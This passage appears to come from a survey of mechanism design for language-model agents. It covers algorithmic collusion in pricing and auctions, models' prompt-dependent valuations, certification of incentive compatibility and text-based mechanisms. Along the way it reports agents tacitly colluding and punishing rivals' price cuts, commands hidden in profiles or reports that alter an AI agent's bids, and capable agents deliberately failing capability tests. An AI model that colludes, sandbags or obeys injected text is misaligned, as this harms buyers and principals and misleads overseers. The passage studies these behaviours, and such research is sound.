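Tran and Yu tested directly for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to change its price for one period, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. Both versions used the same random seeds to minimize other differences. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period.

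Even without collusion, when one firm cuts its price, a rival that only wants to maximise its current profit will lower its own by 29 to 44 percent of that cut. The researchers therefore looked for a larger response that made the cut unprofitable. They also multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should not affect a strategic agent but will affect one drawn to particular numbers.

Of nine models that set prices from a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched only 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, 14 percent above the competitive level, could have been due to chance. For most of the other models, changing the currency unit affected how competitive their prices were, so their high prices probably came from fixed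 rules or attraction to round numbers.

| | Fish and colleagues | Keppo and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Prices, written plans and responses to past prices | Prices for different combinations of agents | Responses to forced price cuts |
| Why prices are high | Agents avoid price wars and respond to rivals' cuts | Patient, similar agents coordinate | Mostly fixed rules, with real punishment only by GPT-5.2 |

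Fish and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent tended to charge about 10 cents less for each dollar less its rival had charged in the previous period. Tran and Yu object that this doesn't prove the agent was punishing its rival. They found a stronger link, 21 cents per dollar, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, even when they told it that only the current period counted.

The pricing study has better evidence than this correlation. The researchers went back to earlier points in their runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices higher by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Concerns about price wars in an agent's notes therefore affected its prices, whether or not its rivals would have started one.

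The two studies largely agree about GPT-5.2. Both found average profits above the competitive level, and the forced price cuts confirm that it retaliates. The studies disagree more about older and smaller models, but Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so it is still unknown whether that model would have punished a price cut. An agent's mention of retaliation is also poor evidence that it will retaliate. Open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated.

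Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever causes them, and that regulators can't observe intent in human executives either. These are good reasons to measure prices, but the cause matters to anyone trying to lower them. Their three patient agents charged $2.00, the price that maximises the agents' combined profit under the paper's demand formula. It is also twice the $1 cost stated in the prompt, and agents in Tran and Yu's experiments often settled on twice their cost because it is a round number. Hiding rivals' prices could break up a cartel, but it would have no effect on an agent that just doubles its cost.

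### Do copies of one model act separately?

The condition for the repeated auction assumes that Ana can raise her bid while Ben's stays the same. If both use the same model with the same prompt, whatever leads her agent to bid more may lead his to do the same. If a developer chooses one rule for both agents in a first-price auction where Ana and Ben each value the item at 1, the best rule is to bid almost zero, since each then wins half the time and pays almost nothing. This works even in a single auction, without patience or punishment.

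A shared rule can also lower the price in a second-price auction, as in the earlier example where all three agents bid four fifths of their principals' values. If they bid half instead, Ana wins with a bid of 5 and pays 4. But Ben could then do better with an agent that bid his full value of 8, which would win him the painting for 5. The shared rule lasts only if Ben can't or doesn't replace his agent.

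So far, copies of the same model seem to act separately when they meet only once. In second-price auctions run by Shah and colleagues, three copies of GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly their values, although each would have earned more on average if all three had bid half their values. An agent might behave differently if it knew that its rivals were copies and would probably reach the same conclusion. Fish and colleagues told their agents nothing about who or what set the other prices, so their results can't show whether it would.

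Training can make copies of a model collude even if nobody intends it. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different scripted rivals and then let it play against itself. When the rival copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but not to answer price cuts, while a rival that often undercut it taught it to match the cuts. After either kind of training, pairs of copies could settle on a price of twice their cost and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only those trained against the undercutting rival punished a deviation.

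This happened in four of nine training runs. The punishment in those markets was weak enough that a price cut of up to 5 percent was still profitable, though a cut of 20 percent was not. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed, so being copies was not enough to make them cooperate. But a firm that trained its agent only to deal with an aggressive competitor could end up in a cartel with anyone who bought the same agent.

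### What a seller can change

A seller can change the auction format, but the better choice depends on the bidders. A first-price auction makes it harder for two people to form a ring, because either can profit by betraying the other. Q-learning algorithms bid much more competitively in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. The regret-minimizing agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied did the opposite when their values differed, and their second-price bids drifted down. Strong language models bid honestly in one-off second-price auctions, but these studies didn't test them in repeated ones. The second-price format therefore seems reasonable for bidders who meet once and can't contact each other, but it is riskier for a seller who deals with the same two firms every week.

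A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, limits her losses in either format. With a reserve of 7, Ana and Ben's ring would have to pay 7 for the painting instead of 5. The seller needs some idea of the bidders' values to set it, because a reserve of 11 would leave the painting unsold.

She can also reveal less about the bids. In the theory that Keppo and colleagues use, a deviation leads to punishment only if the rival detects it. Applied to the repeated first-price auction, their formula gives

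$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that Ben notices when Ana raises her bid. If he always notices, the threshold is one half. If he notices half the time, it rises to two thirds, and if he never notices, low bidding can't last. Their experiments point the same way, since prices were lower when one seller couldn't see the other's.

For Q-learners, however, secrecy made collusion worse. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, the algorithm could work out what any other bid it might have made would have earned, and the bidding became almost competitive. Google began to give advertisers this information when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019. The GPT-4 bidders in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* also received it but still bid well below their value when the prompt stressed low payments. A seller who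 doesn't know what kind of agents she faces can't assume that either openness or secrecy will raise her revenue.

Mixing different agents usually, but not always, lowered prices in these studies. In the double auctions, the average trade price was $91.44 when all sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when the group was mixed, so buyers paid the least when every seller used Claude. A seller running an auction can also rarely choose which models her bidders use.

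She also can't choose their prompts, although these may matter more. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, the price two patient agents charged fell from $2.31 to $1.04. They note that firms have little reason to add such an instruction, and an outsider may be unable to check whether they have.

In theory, adding bidders makes collusion harder to sustain because each one's share of the gains gets smaller. If $n$ bidders with equal values take equal shares of a repeated first-price auction, each expects $1/n$ of the value of each item, and collusion is sustainable only if the discount factor is at least $1 - 1/n$. This threshold rises from one half with two bidders to four fifths with five. An agent that bids thousands of times a day can easily have a discount factor that high. In one study, adding a third Q-learner made low bids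 harder to sustain, but raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 brought them back.

An outsider with a high value protects the seller more. If Dana, who is outside the ring and values the painting at 7, joins the auction, Ana pays 7 instead of 5. But if Dana's agent is another copy that bids half her value, or 3.5, the ring still pays no more than Chloe's 5.

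## Preferences that shift with wording, and guarantees that can be measured

Dana's agent bids too little, but it starts from a value that she gave it. Many agents have to estimate the value themselves from a listing and a few remarks, and their estimate can depend on the wording. Suppose Ana's agent bids 10 for a painting listed as "vintage", but would have bid 7 if the same listing had said "used". Ana and the painting are the same in both cases, so it is unclear which bid is honest.

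### Whose preferences should a truthful report match?

One option is to judge the agent's bids by Ana's own preferences. If she would value the painting at 10 after looking at it properly, the bid of 7 is a misreport, and she misses a gain of 2 when Ben wins with his bid of 8. If she would value it at 7, the bid of 10 is the misreport, and she pays 8 for something worth 7 to her. By this standard the second-price auction is still strategy-proof, and the error is the agent's. But somebody has to find out what Ana wants, and her own answer may also change with the wording.

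The other answer is to define the agent's preferences relative to its prompt. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop a theory for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown to their users. They say an AI system's "preferences" can literally mean whatever training made the system optimise, or can be shorthand for coherent behaviour. In the second sense, if a system's choices are stable enough, an economist can describe them as if the system maximised some utility function. They add that in most settings these preferences depend on the system's instructions, such as an order to make a million dollars.

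If each prompt defines its own type, both of the agent's bids are truthful, and the second-price theorem applies to each. But the theorem no longer protects Ana, because the seller writes the listing and can therefore choose the agent's type. Similarly, a command in Ben's profile that makes the agent bid 4 would give it a type of 4, which it would then report truthfully. For an agent acting for someone else, the principal's preferences are the better standard. The prompt-relative definition suits the problem that Bergemann and colleagues study, where a designer wants to predict and control a system that may have aims of its own.

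Even the looser reading requires coherent choices, which a tester can check for. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent. But in 2025, several of the shopping agents that Bansal and colleagues tested still favoured the first offer so strongly that they would often have bought a different one if the offers had arrived in a different order.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes measuring how much a decision depends on the wording of its rules by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outcomes under two wordings. The same measure works for purchases. Suppose an agent takes the first of two offers 80 percent of the time, whichever product comes first. It buys product A with probability 0.8 when A is first and 0.2 when A is second, so the distance is 0.6. An agent that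 ignored the order would score zero. Tests with reworded listings are harder to interpret, because a buyer may infer something about quality from "vintage" that they wouldn't from "used".

Wording can also change what an agent does with a value it already has. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they reworded the second-price auction rules for Claude Sonnet 5. Hoshino and colleagues found that their agents were less honest in a job market than in an otherwise identical school market, and they conclude that designers should treat documentation as a complement to the rules.

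### Do shifting values favour clock auctions?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. Its argument concerns the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to many items by charging each winner for the loss her presence causes the other bidders. The thesis presents obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as the solution.

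The first claim is right if Ana's preferences are the standard, because a bidder gets no benefit from the theorem when her agent reports the wrong value. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism makes it easier for an agent that already has a value to see that honesty is safe. But an agent that has read the word "used" will leave a clock auction at 7, just as it would have bid 7 in a sealed-bid auction.

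Unstable values can even hurt an agent more in a clock auction than in a sealed one. Suppose Ana's agent reconsiders the painting's value each time the price rises by 50 cents, and settles on 10 or 7 with equal probability. In a sealed auction it bids 10 half the time, and beats Ben half the time. In a clock auction leaving is final, so to outlast Ben it has to settle on 10 at 7.50 and again at 8, which happens at most a quarter of the time. The agent could avoid this by writing down its first value and keeping to it, but then a sealed auction would work equally well.

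In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, clock auctions had an advantage only for weaker models. The prompts gave every bidder its value, so the results concern strategy and don't show whether clock auctions help when preferences are unstable. Guo estimates a "violation parameter" for four models from 2,500 game instances in GTBench, a benchmark of strategic games, but calls the figures illustrative and expects them to change with new model versions. These estimates are not enough to choose an auction format for the models of late 2026.

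### Incentive compatibility with a margin

If agents are only roughly accurate, a seller might settle for a guarantee that holds roughly. A direct mechanism is ε-incentive-compatible if no participant can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ from a misreport while the others are honest:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(f(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \mid \theta_i\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \mid \theta_i\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, r_i.$$

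With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is ordinary Bayesian incentive compatibility. Dube applies the definition to people who instruct agents. If every agent's message is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one available against the other agents, no principal can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misleading her own agent, because a lie can only change which of the mechanism's accepted messages the agent sends. Requiring $\varepsilon = 0$ is usually impractical, since computing an exact equilibrium is intractable in general.

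The definition uses the largest gain, which can be much higher than the average. In Dube's auction with a soft cap on bids, the average gain from lying to the agent was 5.8 for most models, but a client with a value of 300 could gain 14.40. For the five values Dube tested, that auction is therefore 14.4-incentive-compatible.

A small $\varepsilon$ limits how much a participant can gain by misreporting, but other people can still lose much more than $\varepsilon$ as a result. In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids below their true value loses far less than the seller does if all the bidders do this.

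### What it takes to certify an agent

Dube proposes a certificate that identifies the mechanism and the exact version of every agent. It also gives an upper limit on what any principal could gain by misreporting, with the confidence level and sample size for that limit.

The limit has to be an estimate because exact checking is intractable in the worst case. Dube proves the intractability with a mechanism built around a logical formula. In a relabelled version, Ana gets nothing if she is honest. If she lies, she gets a prize worth 1 whenever the other participants' yes-or-no types make the formula true. To check whether Ana can ever gain by lying, a tester has to determine whether any combination of types makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If all combinations are equally likely, her expected gain from lying is the share of them that make it true, and counting those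 is believed to be harder still. With 30 other participants, there are more than a billion combinations.

The difficulty disappears if every type and message can be listed in a table of manageable size. A bidder who can report only 25 values is easy to check, but nobody could list everything a person might write to a language model.

The alternative is to draw random types and measure how much lying would gain in each case. Dube relies on a result by Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik from 2019. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is

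$$N \approx \frac{H^2\left(d + \ln(n/\delta)\right)}{\eta^2}.$$

Here $H$ is the largest possible payoff, $n$ is the number of participants, $\eta$ is the error the tester will accept, $\delta$ is the probability that the error is larger, and $d$ measures how complicated the pattern of gains can be. With two participants, payoffs of up to 300, an acceptable error of 3, a $\delta$ of 5 percent and a $d$ of 1, the formula gives about 47,000 samples. Halving the acceptable error would take four times as many.

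Dube shows that $d$ is a small constant for an agent that multiplies every value by the same number. It could be much larger for a language model that reads free text. Dube's experiment needed only 25 calls per model because the report was a single number and the rival's bids followed a known distribution.

The search for the best lie can introduce another error, which more samples don't correct. Suppose a client in the capped auction values the item at 200, and the tester tries reports only up to 250. The best of these raises the expected surplus from 29.0 to 31.1, so the tester records a gain of 2.1. The client could actually gain 4.3 by reporting about 380. Missing the best lie can only lower the measured gain, because no other report gains more. Dube cites a 2026 study that found such underestimates in auctions designed by deep learning.

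Dube's remedy is to search more thoroughly and then add a statistical margin. For some simple neural networks, software can find the best lie exactly. For other agents, Dube suggests starting the search from many points and says the final figure can then only be too high. That seems too strong for language models, because such a search can still miss the one phrasing that works. A tester who finds a profitable lie has proved that the gain from lying is at least that large, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

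### When the model changes

A certificate for one version of an agent doesn't cover the next, since the new version may send different messages for the same reports. Dube proves a limit on how much worse things can get:

$$G_{\text{new}} \le G_{\text{old}} + 2Ln\Delta$$

$G$ is the most a principal can gain by misreporting, and $n$ is the number of agents. $\Delta$ is the furthest the update moves any agent's message for any report. $L$ is the most anyone's payoff can change when one message moves by one unit.

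The three colleagues choose an office temperature by the median of their reports, and each loses a dollar for every degree between the result and their ideal. If their agents report these ideals exactly, $G_{\text{old}}$ is zero. An update then shifts some reports by up to half a degree. Moving one report by a degree moves the median by at most a degree, so $L$ is 1, and the new gain is at most 2 × 1 × 3 × 0.5, or 3 dollars. The real gain can't exceed 50 cents, a sixth of the bound, because the best a colleague can do is undo the shift in her own report.

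A platform can avoid repeating its tests after every update by adding a margin to the published limit and testing again before the accumulated drift could use up that margin. With a margin of 3 dollars, the colleagues' agents could go through ten updates of 0.04 degrees each without a new test, but a single update of 0.6 degrees would require one.

The bound is harder to use in an auction, where a tiny change can decide who wins. If Ana bids 8.01 against Ben's 8 in a first-price auction, she gains 1.99. If an update lowers her bid by two cents, she loses the auction and gains nothing. No fixed $L$ holds across such jumps, though averaging over many possible rival bids can smooth them out, as it does in Dube's test auction. The platform also has to know $\Delta$, the largest change over all possible reports. When reports are free text, finding $\Delta$ is as hard as finding the best lie.

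Changing an agent's instructions can change its messages as much as changing its model can. Rewording the rules shifted Claude Sonnet 5's bids by 8.70 dollars on average. With three such bidders, even if $L$ were only 1, the bound would allow an extra gain of at least 52 dollars, which is more than any prize in that auction was worth (at most 49 dollars).

Users may not hear that a model has been updated. Dube's logs from July 2026 identify most models by names that a provider can redirect to a newer version, so the published results may no longer describe the models behind those names.

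### What the certificate leaves out

Dube treats an agent as a fixed function of what its principal reports, but Ben's text is also an input. An agent that bids exactly what Ana says would pass every test with a gain of zero, even though a line in Ben's profile could make it bid 4. A tester could add hostile texts to the samples, but the result would cover only those texts, and the attackers that Wang and colleagues trained kept finding new ones.

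The certificate measures each principal's gain while the others are honest. Ana and Ben's ring in the second-price auction would therefore also pass with a gain of zero, because neither could have gained alone. Dube lists collusion among agents as a limit of the theory.

Looking at one principal at a time can also hide the harm a safeguard does. In Dube's example, two agents each choose between hunting a stag and catching a hare. A hare is worth 3. The stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, and nothing to an agent that hunts it alone. If the other agent chooses the stag half the time, the hare is the better choice, since the stag is worth only 2 on average. A filter that forbids stag hunting then appears to leave neither principal worse off. But it prevents both from getting 4 and leaves them with 3 each.

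### When a language model reads the reports and sets the payments

Certification measures the behavior of the agents as they are. A designer can also limit what text can affect, most simply by accepting only numbers or rankings. That works for Ana's bid, but it doesn't help when a participant knows something that no form has a field for.

*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) goes to the opposite extreme by letting participants write whatever they like. A language model reads all the reports, chooses the outcome and sets the payments. In an example from the paper, relabelled here, a company wants to know whether two parts will fit together, which they do only if both are metric or both are imperial. Three people have seen the first part and three others the second, and each is right about the type of part they saw two thirds of the time.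 Each part is equally likely to be metric or imperial, so seeing only one part reveals nothing about the fit, and none of the six would have a reason to trade in a prediction market on the question. The language model can combine their reports to work out the answer.

The paper proves that this mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is truthful and the outcome is nearly the best possible, under two conditions. The model has to choose outcomes that achieve at least a share $1-\delta$ of the best possible welfare, and the participants' knowledge has to overlap enough for any lie to be costly. If the company later learns whether the parts fit, a lie must increase the model's expected error, and everyone's payment falls as that error rises. If the company never learns this, the model must be able to detect that a lie is inconsistent with the other reports, and it pays everyone according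 to how consistent the reports are.

The theorem follows almost directly from these conditions, since the second practically states that lying lowers the liar's pay. The theorem also assumes that participants care only about their payments. But in one of the paper's motivating examples, future residents describe the neighbourhood they would like to live in, and they surely care what the city builds. The example with six people is also less favourable than the paper suggests. A majority of three is right 74 percent of the time, so the company's conclusion about the fit is right only 62 percent of the time.

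The mechanism keeps the full expressiveness of ordinary language, but this lets the seller of a plan write directly to the model that will judge the plan and pay for it.

### Keeping the paid report away from its own grade

*Beyond Self-Resolution* is the same author's response to that weakness. Della Penna accepts the earlier theorem but separates the decision from the payment. An adviser's report may influence what the company decides, but it may affect the evidence that determines her pay only through that decision.

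Suppose a company asks several providers for plans to move its software to a new system. The first step, which Della Penna calls hardening, turns each plan into an official record of claims, forecasts and sources. The company may use all these records to choose a provider. It then pays that provider according to evidence from outside the records, such as hidden tests or a later audit. Finally, a written explanation summarises the decision and its reasons, without changing any payment.

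The separation matters more as more people take part. Suppose $k$ people have seen each part in the earlier example, and each is right two thirds of the time. The company could pay everyone a dollar if its overall conclusion is correct, or it could pay each person a dollar if her report matches the majority of the others who saw the same part, with ties broken by a coin toss. The table shows how much more a person can expect to earn by reporting honestly than by reporting the opposite of what she saw.

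| People per part | Paid for the shared conclusion | Paid for matching the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 11 | 3.4 cents | 23.7 cents |
| 101 | less than 0.01 cents | 33.3 cents |

With 101 people, one report almost never changes the conclusion, so paying for the conclusion gives each person little reason to be honest. The majority of the others' reports becomes a more reliable standard as the group grows. But honesty is only one equilibrium of the second scheme. If everyone always writes "metric", everyone is paid every time, and copies of one model might well settle on the same word. Della Penna acknowledges that the design doesn't prevent collusion and fails if one person controls several of the identities.

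In practice an evaluator may still see traces of the report it is supposed to ignore. Let $\lambda$ be this leakage, the largest total variation distance between the evaluator's actual verdicts and those of a reference evaluator that the report can't influence. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains optimal if

$$\gamma > D + 2S\lambda.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest margin by which honest advice earns more than misleading advice under the reference evaluator, $D$ is the most an adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, and $S$ is the range of possible payments. The factor of two is exact because an evaluator biased towards one verdict can underpay the honest adviser and overpay one who caters to the bias, each by up to $S\lambda$.

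Suppose payments range from 0 to 100 dollars, honesty is worth 15 dollars, and a provider would gain 8 dollars from winning the contract. With a leakage of 0.05, the right-hand side is 8 + 10 = 18, which exceeds 15, so the guarantee fails. The company can restore it by using the reference evaluator in more than 30 percent of cases, chosen at random in a way the adviser can't predict or influence. It could also multiply all payments by more than 1.6. But if the leakage were 0.08, the evaluator's errors could be worth 16 dollars, more than honesty is, and raising payments wouldn't restore the guarantee because the possible gain from manipulation would grow faster than the gain from honesty.

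The leakage is as hard to certify as Dube's gains. Tests can show that it is at least a certain size, but no practical number of them can rule out a larger leakage. Della Penna therefore looks for an upper limit in the design. One method is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single report can change the odds of any verdict by more than a set factor. For a leakage of at most 0.05, that factor is about 1.05. The noise also makes the verdicts less informative, which lowers the reward for good advice.

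The theorem assumes there is a payment that would reward honesty if there were no leakage, but one can be hard to find. If the company always hires the provider its advisers recommend, it never learns how the others would have done, so standard scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts.

The design loses some of what free text can express. Two reports with the same official content have to count as the same report, so a caveat that the hardening step fails to record can't affect the decision or the payment. If a language model does the hardening, that step is also open to attack through commands hidden in reports.

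### Agents that describe their own skills

A market for tasks has the same problem before any work begins, because agents may win work by describing themselves well. Von Allmen (2026) addresses this problem in *Robustly Incentive Compatible Task Allocation for Agents with Textually Self-Described Skills*, a workshop poster. According to Della Penna, the manuscript was not public in July 2026, so outsiders could not check its theorem or the conditions behind it.

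An honest description is useful only if the agent knows its own abilities. *MarketBench* (2026) models a principal who can give a task to the better of two agents, give it to the worse one, or pay both to attempt it. Suppose the better agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent, independently of each other. Paying both raises the chance of success to 85 percent. If each agent knew in advance whether it could do the task, the principal could reach the same 85 percent while paying only one. If the agents know only their average success rates, honest reports add nothing to what the principal could learn from past results.

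Payments can discourage exaggeration if somebody checks at least some of the claims. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents report how relevant they are to a task, and the system selects those with the highest reports. An additional payment, with occasional audits, increases the advantage of honesty over any misreport that would change the selection. The paper credits the exact version of this guarantee to Craig Boutilier's 2011 work. Its own contribution concerns systems that apply the rule only approximately.

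Tests offer firmer protection than descriptions, because a weak agent can copy a strong agent's description word for word but can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the premise that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one, so the remaining danger is that a capable agent deliberately fails the test. In one of their models, a designer tests an agent and then decides what it may do, knowing that it may be biased towards actions she doesn't want. If more capable agents are less biased, she can do as well as if she knew each agent's abilities and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, testing gains her nothing, and the best she can do is give every agent the same permissions.
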